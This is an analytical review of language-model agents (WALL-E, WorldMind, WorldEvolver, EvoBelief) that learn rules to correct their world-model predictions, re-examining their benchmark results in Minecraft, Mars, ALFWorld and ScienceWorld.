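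This explains why some learned rules, such as those against returning to a searched place or placing a second table, predict failures that wouldn't happen. The loop can reject an action that would work but waste time only by falsely predicting that the action will fail.

### One decision, step by step

Zhou and colleagues print a sample observation from Mars in which the agent stands on grass facing a table. It carries two saplings, two wooden pickaxes and a wooden sword. Suppose that it wants a stone pickaxe, that recipes in this world are the ordinary ones, and that the published rules are in force. A decision could then go like this:

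1. The agent proposes to make a stone pickaxe.
2. The frozen model predicts success, perhaps because a table is nearby.
3. The rule that requires a table raises no objection. The rule about materials finds neither wood nor stone in the inventory and returns a failure, which overrides the prediction. Its suggestion lists one wood and one stone as missing.
4. The agent reads this and proposes to mine one stone.
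5. The frozen model predicts success again. The rule that mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe finds one in the inventory, and no other rule applies, so the proposal passes.
6. The agent carries out the action, and the system stores the real outcome next to the predicted one.

That observation contains no stone, and no published rule checks for stone, so the second prediction comes from the frozen model alone. If the action fails, the system can learn from the mistake.

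The limit on revisions can matter too. Another published rule predicts that placing an object will fail if the agent lacks the materials, but its Python version checks the inventory for the finished object. In this game the agent builds tables directly from raw materials and never carries them. The printed code therefore rejects every attempt to place a table, and the agent could get one only by running out of revisions. A single successful placement in the record should have removed this rule, so either the check failed to remove it or the printed code differs slightly from the code that ran.

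### Minecraft and ALFWorld

The Minecraft experiments used 24 test tasks, four at each of six levels from wood to redstone, with ten minutes for each attempt. WALL-E completed 69% of the tasks on average. GITM, which reuses stored records of successful attempts as examples, completed 54%, and DEPS, which has a language model explain its failed plans and revise them, completed 37%. Zhou and colleagues describe the advantage as "15–30%", but these are percentage points, 15 over GITM and 32 over DEPS. WALL-E completed 28% more tasks than GITM and 86% more than DEPS.

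Much of WALL-E's lead over GITM comes from the gold tasks, where WALL-E completed 69% and GITM 29%. Across the other five levels, the lead is about 10 points. The gold tasks also account for most of WALL-E's advantage over human players, who averaged 59% in earlier work. Without the gold tasks, the humans average 67% and WALL-E 69%.

WALL-E also used fewer tokens, about 60,000 per task compared with 75,000 for GITM and 94,000 for DEPS. Checking every action uses extra tokens on easy tasks, and on the wooden ones WALL-E used more than twice as many as GITM, but on the diamond tasks it used about half as many. Part of this saving comes from how Zhou and colleagues count tokens. They assign every failed task the maximum number, so an agent that succeeds more often gets a lower average.

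In ALFWorld, the first WALL-E reached 95% after six rounds of learning. Zhou and colleagues call this a record, but their table lists the same 95% for RAFA, an earlier agent that plans with a language model's uncorrected predictions. This is further evidence that ALFWorld mostly matches the prior. WALL-E 2.0 reached 98% after four rounds, solving about four more of the 134 tasks. Scripts also turned the game's text into a structured record of where the agent was, what it held and what it had seen, which may have helped independently of the rules. Later ALFWorld experiments often use different step limits and prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with these.

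### Mars, and the agent to beat

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a better test because it was built to contradict the language model's prior knowledge. It starts from Crafter, a game in which the player explores a 64-by-64 grid, sees only a small part of it at a time, and tries to unlock 22 achievements while staying alive. GPT-4 answered 81% of a quiz on Crafter's ordinary rules correctly, so it already knew most of them.

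Tang and colleagues then changed the rules in three ways. Terrain changes move resources or alter what is safe to walk on. Survival changes affect creatures and food, for example by making zombies edible. Task changes alter what mining yields, which tools it requires, and what tables and furnaces are made of. In one world, grass yields wood, trees yield stone, stone yields diamonds, and a table requires two diamonds. A search program confirms that every achievement is still possible. After five episodes of practice, skilled Crafter players earned rewards between 16 and 18 in the seven altered worlds used in the experiments.

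The reward is 1 for each achievement unlocked, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. The score combines the success rates of the 22 achievements:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1,

where s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. An agent that unlocks every achievement half the time scores 50%. One that always unlocks the same 11 and never the others scores only 9%, although both average 11 achievements per episode. The score therefore favours an agent that sometimes manages the rare ones.

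The best earlier language-model agent on Mars was Tang and colleagues' own, *induction from reflection* (IfR). Whenever the agent finishes or abandons a subgoal, GPT-4 reviews what happened and writes down a possible rule of the game. The rules go into a library, along with plans that worked. The agent reads both as text when it chooses tasks, plans and acts, but nothing forces it to follow the rules.

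At best, 68% of IfR's rules were correct, and they captured only about 28% of the true rules. The prior caused some of these errors. In a world where mining a diamond yields coal and requires no tool, the agent rarely tried to mine one without an iron pickaxe. When it did so by accident and received coal, it recorded that mining a diamond yields a diamond.

### Reading the Mars results

WALL-E 2.0 and IfR both used GPT-4, with five learning episodes and nine test trials in each world. The table also includes DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains a neural world model from scratch.

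| World (what changed) | WALL-E 2.0 | IfR | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (nothing) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 13.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Tasks | 6.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 5.5 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and tasks | 3.2 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Average without Default | 6.7 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

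WALL-E 2.0 leads IfR by about 1.2 on average, but IfR does better in two of the three worlds with two kinds of change and ties in the third. Even ReAct, which learns no rules, earned more than WALL-E where terrain and survival changed (6.7 versus 5.5).

Leaving out the Survival world shrinks WALL-E's average lead from 1.2 to about 0.4, which could easily be chance, judging by the spread between trials. Its lead in score holds up better. Without Survival, WALL-E averages 9.3% and IfR 5.9%, so WALL-E does seem to reach rare achievements more often.

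The Survival world is also an odd place to look for proof that an agent can overcome its prior. Its cows shoot arrows, but its recipes and mining rules are exactly those of ordinary Crafter, and the published rules for Mars are all about making, placing and mining. Its zombies and skeletons also do no harm unless the player eats a skeleton, which may leave the agent more time to craft. (The world isn't easier for everyone, since IfR and DreamerV3 both did worse there than in Default.)

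In the four worlds with altered tasks, which contradict the prior about the agent's own actions, WALL-E 2.0 averages 4.2 and IfR 4.0. One likely reason for the small gap is that predicting success or failure doesn't capture what these worlds change. If mining stone works but yields a diamond, no failure rule can record the unexpected result. An edge in the knowledge graph could, but the agent would still have to think of using it when planning.

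Rules also have to come from the world the agent acts in. The published rule that mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe is false in all four of these worlds, where bare hands are enough, so it presumably came from a world with ordinary mining. Such a mismatch can lower an agent's reward. When Tang and colleagues gave ReAct a correct description of ordinary Crafter and put it in the world where only tasks had changed, its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8.

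In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Zhou and colleagues report that WALL-E leads in Mars by "16.1%–51.6% of success rate". The 2025 preprint applies the same range to reward, and the conference slides call it a "reward gain". The 51.6% is actually WALL-E's lead over IfR in *score*, 15.3 against 7.4, divided by WALL-E's own 15.3. The usual calculation divides by IfR's result and gives 107%. For reward, dividing by WALL-E's result gives 17.9% and dividing by IfR's gives 21.8%, and the preprint contains both figures. Neither the 16.1% nor the claimed gain of "at least 61.7%" in score follows from the printed averages. The reporting is muddled rather than exaggerated, since dividing by WALL-E's own result makes its lead look smaller.

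The score averages are also inconsistent, because they leave out Default for WALL-E but include it for the other agents. Over the seven altered worlds alone, WALL-E 2.0 averages 15.2% and IfR averages 6.6%.

### Where the rules do their work

Zhou and colleagues also compared agents that read the rules in their own prompts with agents whose world model applied the rules to its predictions.

| Rules and world model | Minecraft success (%) | Minecraft without gold tasks (%) | Mars reward | Mars score (%) |
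|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37 | 40 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| World model without rules | 38 | 42 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Rules in the agent's prompt, no world model | 61 | 67 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Rules in the world model | 69 | 69 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Rules in both | 67 | 68 | 6.3 | 13.1 |

An uncorrected world model barely helps in either environment. This makes sense if the same language model both proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, since an error about the environment that leads it to propose an action will probably also lead it to predict success.

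Having the rules matters far more than where they are placed. In Minecraft, putting them in the agent's prompt accounts for 24 of the 32 points gained. Moving them to the world model adds the other 8, about 6 of which come from the gold tasks. But the move also means that the rules are enforced and that the agent gets specific advice about each failure and several chances to revise. A fairer comparison would give an agent with the rules in its prompt the same number of chances to revise.

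The Mars rows may not be a true ablation, because Zhou and colleagues probably reused baseline results for two of them. The figures for an agent with neither, 3.6 and 4.0, are exactly the averages of Reflexion, a baseline that reflects on its past attempts. The figures for rules in the agent's prompt, 5.5 and 7.4, are exactly IfR's, and IfR averages 7.4 only when Default is included. If the results were reused, the step from 5.5 to 6.7 compares two different systems with different rules, and is weak evidence about where to put a given set of rules. The Minecraft comparison is better evidence, since its result for rules in the prompt doesn't match any outside baseline.

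### Fewer steps, and a remaining gap

WALL-E 2.0 learned from 5,600 steps in the environment, while DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world. DreamerV3 earned more reward on average, 7.9 against 6.7, and did better in five of the seven altered worlds, but WALL-E had the higher average score. The step counts don't reflect what GPT-4 had already learned from text, including most of Crafter's ordinary rules, whereas DreamerV3 started with no prior knowledge.

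DreamerV3 transfers poorly to a changed world. When Tang and colleagues trained it on ordinary Crafter and moved it to the altered worlds without further training, its average reward was 3.6, the same as that of the language-model agent without rules. WALL-E's approach looks much better than DreamerV3's for someone who can run only a few episodes in a new environment, though DreamerV3 is the stronger choice by reward if a simulator can easily run a million steps.

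WALL-E's reward in Mars rose from 3.6 to 6.7 as its cover rate climbed to 92.3%. Adding a library of successful plans to the same base agent raised the reward only to 4.5. At WALL-E's final cover rate, the rules correct more than nine in ten of the model's mistaken predictions, but the reward is still far below the 16 to 18 of skilled players. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from something the cover rate doesn't measure, such as good actions that the agent never proposed.

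Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the true rules as text in the world with altered survival and tasks. Its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, more than WALL-E or IfR earned there with the rules they had learned, but only about half of DreamerV3's 9.6. Knowing the rules helped, but the model often failed to plan with them. In one case the agent correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, but its new plan began with gathering more wood. A code rule could have blocked the attempt to place the table, but the language model would still have had to propose looking for diamonds.

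## Correcting predictions during deployment

Zhou and colleagues had WALL-E learn its rules in practice episodes before testing it. Two systems from 2026, WorldMind and WorldEvolver, start with an empty memory and keep learning while they work, so they can use a mistake in one task to correct a prediction in the next. Both leave the model frozen and add what they learn to its prompt as text. WorldEvolver's predictions improve a great deal, but neither system completes many more tasks as a result, and much of WorldMind's gain comes from advice about what to do rather than from corrected predictions.

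### How WorldMind writes a rule

Ren and colleagues built WorldMind for simulated homes, where the agent sees camera images and gives commands such as "find", "pick up" and "slice". It works in a loop:

1. The agent reads the task, the current observation and any relevant entries from memory. It then writes a plan in which each action comes with a prediction of the resulting state.
2. The agent acts, and a language model turns the real result into a short description.
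3. A language model acting as judge looks for a factual contradiction between the description and the prediction.
4. If there is one, a language model works out the cause and writes a general rule.
5. If the task succeeds, a language model also condenses the successful steps into a reusable workflow.

For example, the agent predicts that it will put an object in the right place, but it is standing too far away and the simulator reports an invalid action. The resulting rule is to go to the destination before placing anything. A workflow covers a whole type of task. To heat an object, the agent should find it, carry it to the microwave, open the door, heat it, take it out and carry it to its destination.

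The judge is told to presume that the prediction was right unless the description contradicts it. An empty hand contradicts a prediction that the agent would be holding the apple, but a description that mentions only a knife doesn't contradict a prediction that mentions only the fridge. This leniency prevents the system from writing a rule for every difference in wording, but it also hides effects the agent failed to predict, such as the cup filling in the sink.

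The agent also skips the prediction when it can't see the object it needs and doesn't know where that object is. This avoids useless rules about things the agent could not have foreseen.

WorldMind stores each new entry unless it is at least 95% similar to an existing one, and retrieves the two entries closest in meaning to the current task. Unlike WALL-E, it doesn't test a rule on other transitions before using it. The agent writes each action before the prediction about it, so the prediction can't stop that action and is mainly useful for exposing mistakes to learn from.

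Some of the rules give the agent no new information. For example, WorldMind's prompt already includes the fact that the agent can pick something up only if its hand is empty, and one of the sample rules repeats this. Such a rule can still help as a reminder.

### What WorldMind gained

Ren and colleagues tested WorldMind on two household benchmarks, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. EB-ALFRED has 50 tasks in each of its subsets, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), and the WorldMind experiments used five subsets. One task is therefore worth 0.4 percentage points, and the EB-Habitat scores move in the same steps. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

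| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Best other method | Rules only | Workflows only | WorldMind (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED, GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| EB-ALFRED, GPT-4.1-mini | 41.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| EB-Habitat, GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.6 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| EB-Habitat, GPT-4.1-mini | 41.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

WorldMind completed 9 to 23 more tasks than ReAct and 1 to 9 more than the next-best method. In three of the four rows, the next-best method is SimuRA, which simulates outcomes within the current task but stores nothing for later tasks. The standard error of a score on 250 tasks is about three percentage points, so the gains over ReAct with GPT-4.1-mini are probably real, but the lead over SimuRA could be chance.

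Stronger models gained less from WorldMind. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4.1 rose from 62.4% to 64.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 67.2% to 70.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 75.2% to 76.0%, a gain of only two tasks.

On EB-Habitat with GPT-3.5-turbo, WorldMind reduced failures from invalid actions from 105 to 67, but timeouts rose from 4 to 30, offsetting 26 of the 38 failures avoided. Ren and colleagues see the timeouts as longer attempts from which the agent could still recover, and the agent did complete more of the intermediate steps (56.7%, up from 50.4%). Still, an agent may learn to follow the simulator's rules without getting better at finishing the task.

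Models can also use each other's memories. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 48.8% on EB-ALFRED with entries collected by GPT-4.1-mini, slightly more than with its own. GPT-4.1-mini reached 54.2% on EB-Habitat with entries collected by GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 50.8% with its own. (A score of 54.2% isn't possible on 250 tasks, so that figure may be a mistake.) One would expect this if the entries describe the environment and not one model's quirks. A borrowed memory may also help because it is full from the first task. But the entries were apparently collected on the same benchmark, so some of the workflows may come from the test tasks.

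### Rules, workflows and the judge

Workflows alone led to higher success than rules alone in all four rows of the table, although Ren and colleagues write that the rules account for more of the gain. Adding the rules to the workflows raised success by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. With GPT-3.5-turbo on EB-ALFRED, the rules alone lowered success from 44.4% to 42.4%, though a difference of five tasks may be chance.

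The distinction between rules and workflows matters for world alignment because only the rules come from prediction errors. A workflow is advice about which actions to choose, so it is part of the policy, and an agent could collect workflows without predicting anything.

A second experiment kept the prompt the same and switched parts of the memory system on and off. It used GPT-3.5-turbo on three of the EB-ALFRED subsets and gave partial credit for completed steps:

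| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory and no judge | 45.0 |
| Raw records of successful attempts | 36.0 |
| Rules and workflows, no judge | 33.9 |
| Rules and judge, no workflows | 46.1 |
| Full system | 58.9 |

Removing the judge lowered performance by 25 points, leaving the agent well below the version with no memory. Without the judge, the system presumably wrote rules about predictions that hadn't been wrong. WALL-E's unpruned rules hurt performance similarly in Mars, so both systems seem to depend heavily on filtering out bad rules. Using raw records also hurt performance, which is another reason not to paste logs into a prompt.

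With the judge in place, the rules alone added only about one point, and workflows then added almost 13 more. The experiment didn't test workflows without rules, so it can't show whether the rules contributed to that larger gain.

The starting point of 45.0 is also low. ReAct averages 54.7 on the same three subsets. WorldMind's prompt without its memory scores about ten points lower, perhaps because writing a prediction for every action distracts the model. The full system gains 14 points over this starting point but only four over ReAct.

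False entries can wipe out the benefit. When Ren and colleagues replaced 20% of the stored entries with plausible but wrong ones, the partial-credit score on the basic subset fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below ReAct's 55.3. The order of the tasks mattered as well, with scores from 53.3 to 73.3 over five shuffles. (These scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the runs probably used fewer than 50 tasks.)

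More memory didn't always help. Success on EB-ALFRED with GPT-3.5-turbo was 46.8% with a limit of 20 entries, 43.2% with 30 and 48.0% with 50. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to entries from a run of similar tasks crowding more useful ones out of the top two. Retrieving three entries instead of two raised the 30-entry result to 46.8%, which fits their explanation, but a difference of nine tasks could also be noise.

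### WorldEvolver's two memories

WorldEvolver, a system by Zhang and colleagues, compares predictions and observations as lists of small facts. It keeps the world model separate from the agent, although both use the same frozen language model.

Its first memory stores every real transition. Before predicting the result of an action, the system retrieves the five stored transitions whose actions have the highest Jaccard score with it. This score is the number of words two actions share divided by the number of different words across the two. "Take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" and "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" share four of their seven different words, so they score 0.57. "Go to garbagecan 1" scores only 0.25 against the first action, although it may be more informative about what is in the bin.

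The second memory holds rules. When the predicted and observed facts differ, a language model looks for something that was predicted to change but didn't, and writes a rule such as "Examining an object does not move it." Like WALL-E's failure rules, these rules can only remove predicted changes that don't happen, not add effects missing from the prediction.

Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1. Each later observation that supports the rule raises its score by 1 divided by the number of stored rules, and each one that contradicts it lowers the score by the same amount. The world model receives only rules with a positive score. A new rule therefore takes effect before any further evidence arrives, and it becomes harder to exclude as the memory grows. With two rules in memory, two contradictions are enough to exclude one of them, but with 50 rules it takes about 50.

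At each step the agent drafts an action, and the world model predicts the result. If the prediction passes a confidence check, the agent sees it and chooses again. If the agent picks a different action, the world model predicts that result too, but only for the system to compare with the real outcome. The agent doesn't see this second prediction, so it may switch to an action without knowing its predicted result.

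### Withholding doubtful predictions

The confidence check uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own prediction. If the prediction has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its confidence is their geometric mean:

q = exp( (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ ).

The agent sees the prediction if q is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise it gets no foresight for that step.

Suppose the world model uses 20 tokens to predict what the agent will find in the fridge. It gives 19 of them a probability of 0.999 each, because the phrasing is routine, but gives the word "apple" only 0.5. The probability of the whole text is about 0.49, and q is the twentieth root of that, or about 0.965. The model's confidence therefore looks high even though it is very uncertain about the only word that matters to the agent.

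Zhang and colleagues therefore need extremely high thresholds, and report good results near 0.99999. At that level, a 20-token prediction passes only if the model gives the whole text a probability of at least 99.98%, so the coin-toss prediction does not pass. They chose the thresholds by checking how q related to accuracy on recorded trajectories, without using task results.

Even so, the filter let most predictions through. In ALFWorld, one agent using the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 saw a prediction at 17,867 steps. ALFWorld's 134 tasks, with five attempts of at most 30 steps each, allow 20,100 steps in total, so the filter withheld at most 11% of the predictions. The same calculation for ScienceWorld gives upper limits of 15% to 19%, depending on the agent.

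### Better predictions, few extra successes

ScienceWorld, the other test environment, has 30 interactive science experiments on 10 topics, with 7,200 variations (*MemCompiler*, 2026). On recorded trajectories, WorldEvolver raised Gemma 4's exact-match accuracy from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Most of the gain came from the stored transitions, which alone raised accuracy to 47.2% in ALFWorld and 34.7% in ScienceWorld. The rules alone raised it to 7.5% and 2.7%.

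Part of this gain again comes from phrasing, which the model can copy from the retrieved transitions. A measure of similarity in meaning rose much less, from 68 to 80 in ALFWorld and from 52 to 74 in ScienceWorld.

Zhang and colleagues also cleared the memories before every trajectory, to see how much carried over from earlier ones. Accuracy fell only to 43.9% in ALFWorld, so most of the gain there came from earlier steps in the same trajectory. In ScienceWorld it fell to 20.7%, so the system had learned a lot from earlier trajectories.

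The effect on task success was much smaller. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of five attempts. ReflAct is a variant of ReAct that compares its situation with its goal before each action. The middle column for each model gives the results for a version without the filter, which apparently showed the agent every prediction.

| Agent and environment | Gemma 4, no world model | Unfiltered | Filtered | GPT-5.4-mini, no world model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
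|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ALFWorld | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| ReflAct, ALFWorld | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| ReAct, ScienceWorld | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

With WorldEvolver, Gemma 4 solved seven more of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks with either agent, the best result. In ALFWorld it solved two or three more out of 134. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two rows and got worse in the other two. The confidence intervals overlap with those of the plain agent in every row. These results allow five attempts per task, which is generous for a deployed agent. On the first attempt, Gemma 4's ReAct agent did better with WorldEvolver in ScienceWorld (36.7% against 28.9%) but worse in ALFWorld (19.4% against 22.4%).

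One reason for the small effect is that Gemma 4 changed its drafted action at only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction. Clearing the memories before each task had sharply reduced prediction accuracy in ScienceWorld, but it lowered task success there by only about one point. (The agents in that test had no filter, and they kept their memories across the five attempts at a task.) The main reason for learning during deployment was to apply lessons from one task to another, and there is little sign that this helped the agent complete tasks.

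### Agents that misuse a forecast

Withholding predictions makes sense only if a bad prediction is worse than none. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving a ReAct agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect predictions on trajectories recorded from a teacher, and measuring how often it chose the teacher's action. Noisy predictions lowered agreement and perfect predictions raised it. The gain from perfect predictions may be partly an artefact, because a recorded trajectory contains only the outcome of the teacher's own action, and an agent that reads "You pick up the apple" can guess what the teacher did.

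The task results support the first half. With GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, showing every prediction lowered the agents' scores by five or six points compared with having no world model. The filter recovered all of that loss for ReAct and less than half for ReflAct. It improved on the unfiltered version in all eight comparisons, so withholding some predictions seems to help, mostly by keeping them from hurting performance.

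But an agent can also make mistakes when its forecasts are correct. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting in the real one, so every simulated result was correct. Using the copy was optional. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, steering a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With the copy available, average success fell for six of the nine models, most of all for Llama 4 Maverick (from 35% to 27%). It rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

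Some models hardly used the copy. In the agent tasks, the share of cases with at least one simulation ranged from 7% to almost 100%, and GPT-5's was 21%. Llama 4 Maverick simulated in nearly every case and lost the most performance. Li and colleagues also cite a figure of fewer than 1% of episodes, which comes from a separate set of image questions, where GPT-5 never ran a simulation.

Making the models simulate before acting lowered the average further in every task. Success was also lower when agents ran more simulations, partly because confused agents ask for more of them. Many agents looped or kept replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tend to simulate a single guess to confirm it, and they recommend simulating several options and comparing the results. They tested nothing newer than GPT-5, and the GPT-5 family already gained slightly, so current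 models may handle simulations better.

WorldEvolver has the same weakness, since it forecasts the result of only one drafted action and leaves the agent to decide how to use the forecast. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao et al., 2026) reuses WorldEvolver's memories but predicts the results of several candidate actions. A language model gives each predicted result a score C from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(−C/10). If two candidates score 20 and 40, the first gets 88% of the weight. The agent sees all the predictions and weights before it chooses.

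With Gemma 4 in ALFWorld, this agent completed 65.7% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for ReAct and 16.4% for WorldEvolver. It also remembers lessons about which actions to propose and choose, so the comparison of candidates may not deserve all the credit. (In the same tests WorldEvolver did worse than ReAct in four of six cases, whereas *EvoBelief* found it better in seven of eight.)

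### Whether token probability measures being right

The score q measures the model's confidence in its next word, given everything in its prompt. It is only loosely related to whether the prediction is true, and would be far too high if read as a probability of being right. Gemma 4's average confidence was 0.99 in ALFWorld, while its predictions scored 0.76 for word overlap with the real observations. In ScienceWorld the figures were 0.98 and 0.61.

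Zhang and colleagues use the confidence q only to rank predictions. Of two predictions with different accuracy, the more accurate one had the higher confidence 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording may explain part of this modest success. After five observations in the simulator's style, a model assigns higher probability to its phrasing and also matches the real text more closely, whether or not the facts are right. Wording can also lower q for a correct prediction, as when the model splits its probability between two ways of saying that the fridge is open.

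The more serious problem is that the memories affect the confidence. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and it tried to take the second from a bin. WorldEvolver retrieved one earlier transition in which the agent took the first bottle from a shelf and another in which it saw the second bottle in the bin. The world model predicted success, but the simulator returned "Nothing happens", perhaps because the agent was still holding the first bottle. Both transitions were accurate and relevant, yet they made the wrong prediction look more likely. A false rule in the second memory could do the same, so q is least useful where the system has learned something wrong.

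Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues suggest asking those models for the prediction several times and checking whether the answers agree. But if the model reads the same misleading memory each time, its answers may agree and still be wrong. A more direct check would be to count how often earlier predictions about the same kind of action came true. WorldEvolver could do this with the comparisons it already makes after every step.

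## Running experiments and deciding when a rule can be trusted

WorldMind and WorldEvolver write a rule after a single surprise and use it immediately. But a surprise usually has several possible explanations, and an agent that just carries on with its tasks may never learn which one is right. The October 2026 paper *EvoBelief* illustrates this with an agent that has to synthesise a compound, X. The language model predicts that X is stable up to 120 °C, but X decomposes when the agent heats it to 100 °C. The cause could be the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel. If the agent always heats X for the same time in the same vessel, every later failure fits all three explanations. Selecting rules by coverage wouldn't help, because the three possible rules would correct the same mistakes.

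An experiment can separate temperature, duration and vessel as possible causes of X's decomposition. Suppose the agent heats a fresh portion of X to 100 °C again, but only briefly and in a different vessel. If X still decomposes, neither the duration nor the vessel can be the whole explanation. If it stays intact, temperature alone isn't the cause, and the agent needs another experiment to choose between duration and vessel.

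The answer also affects how the agent should analyse X. If temperature is the cause, it should use liquid chromatography instead of gas chromatography, which heats the sample. If the vessel is the cause, it only needs to change the vessel.

Agents sometimes jump to conclusions. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 5 that was learning which gems it could fuse in the game GemForge. After one failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating the same plan.

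### From hypothesis to rule

EvoBelief keeps the language model frozen and starts with an empty store of knowledge. Each entry is a hypothesis of the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, then Y will happen. A can be a single action, a procedure or a measurement, and Y has to be something the agent can observe. The system forms a hypothesis when a prediction turns out wrong, or when the agent doesn't know something that would change its next decision. It can keep rival hypotheses about the same surprise.

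Some evidence comes from ordinary tasks that happen to test a hypothesis. The rest comes from experiments, which the system runs only if

- at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions,
- no established rule or available reading already answers the question, and
- the agent can set up the required conditions within its remaining budget.

Before an experiment, the system specifies which results would support or refute each hypothesis. A test is inconclusive if the required condition never held or the agent couldn't see the outcome. Interface errors, such as a command the simulator couldn't parse, don't count as evidence.

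A hypothesis H becomes a rule that can change predictions and plans only when

N_ep ≥ τ_ep, N_bind ≥ τ_bind and N_test ≥ τ_test.

The three counts are the numbers of distinct episodes, distinct sets of objects and independent tests among H's supporting observations. Where episodes are short, EvoBelief requires two episodes, two sets of objects and at least one supporting observation that is independent of any decision H influenced. The surprise that first suggested H is never enough by itself.

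Take the hypothesis that X decomposes at 90 °C or above, and suppose all three thresholds are 2. An evidence log might look like this:

| Episode | Batch | What happened | Verdict | Episodes, batches, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X decomposes at 100 °C during a task | Suggests the hypothesis | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | A | Experiment: X decomposes at 100 °C after brief heating in another vessel | Support | 1, 1, 1 |
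| 1 | A | A second instrument confirms this result | Part of the same test | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | B | The agent heats X to 95 °C but loses the sample before analysing it | Inconclusive | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | B | X decomposes at 95 °C during a task | Support, so H becomes a rule | 2, 2, 2 |
| 6 | C | X stays intact at 100 °C under nitrogen | Counterexample | 2, 2, 2 |

After the counterexample, the system narrows the rule to the conditions that its remaining evidence covers, then counts again. Both supports came from heating X in air, so the rule survives but now applies only to heating in air. If only one had, the counts would fall to 1 and the system would *demote* the rule. A demoted rule stops affecting decisions, but the system keeps its evidence and can restore the rule later. The system *retires* a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

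To choose an action, the language model proposes actions and predicts their results without access to the rules. Code then changes a prediction if an established rule applies. The code can also chain rules into a short plan and carry out the first step, even if the model never proposed it. WALL-E can't plan this way, which probably hurt its performance in Mars, where blocking bad actions didn't lead the model to propose good ones.

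The system doesn't experiment on questions that an established rule already answers, so a rule that wrongly predicts failure could last a long time, as it could in WALL-E.

### Results in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

*EvoBelief* compares its system with WorldEvolver, with ReAct, and with a version of the same agent that predicts outcomes but has no learned rules. All of them used the same software, and each had one attempt per task. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

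| System | ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 33.6 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| No learned rules | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 71.1 |

EvoBelief clearly beats the version without learned rules in all four columns. It also clearly beats WorldEvolver in ALFWorld, but its lead in ScienceWorld could be due to chance.

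Recalling past experience can replace some of this. When the researchers gave every agent up to four relevant transitions from earlier episodes, WorldEvolver's ALFWorld scores rose to 59.0% and, with GPT-5.4, 72.4%. EvoBelief's rose less, to 68.7% and 76.9%. The 4.5-point gap with GPT-5.4 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

EvoBelief ran no experiments in ALFWorld, so its results there don't show whether experiments help. All its evidence came from ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4, the system established eight rules, which changed 304 of the agent's decisions. In 254 of those, the agent went somewhere, guided by rules such as "going to a receptacle reveals its contents". The rules about heating, cooling and cleaning changed only 18. One changed decision can determine whether the agent completes a task, as it did for the mug that the agent had to cool at the fridge, but much of the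 gain may come from searching more systematically.

In ScienceWorld, by contrast, the system started 54 experiments, which used 424 actions, but established rules guided only 14 decisions. The experiments seem to have helped mainly by answering questions about the task in progress.

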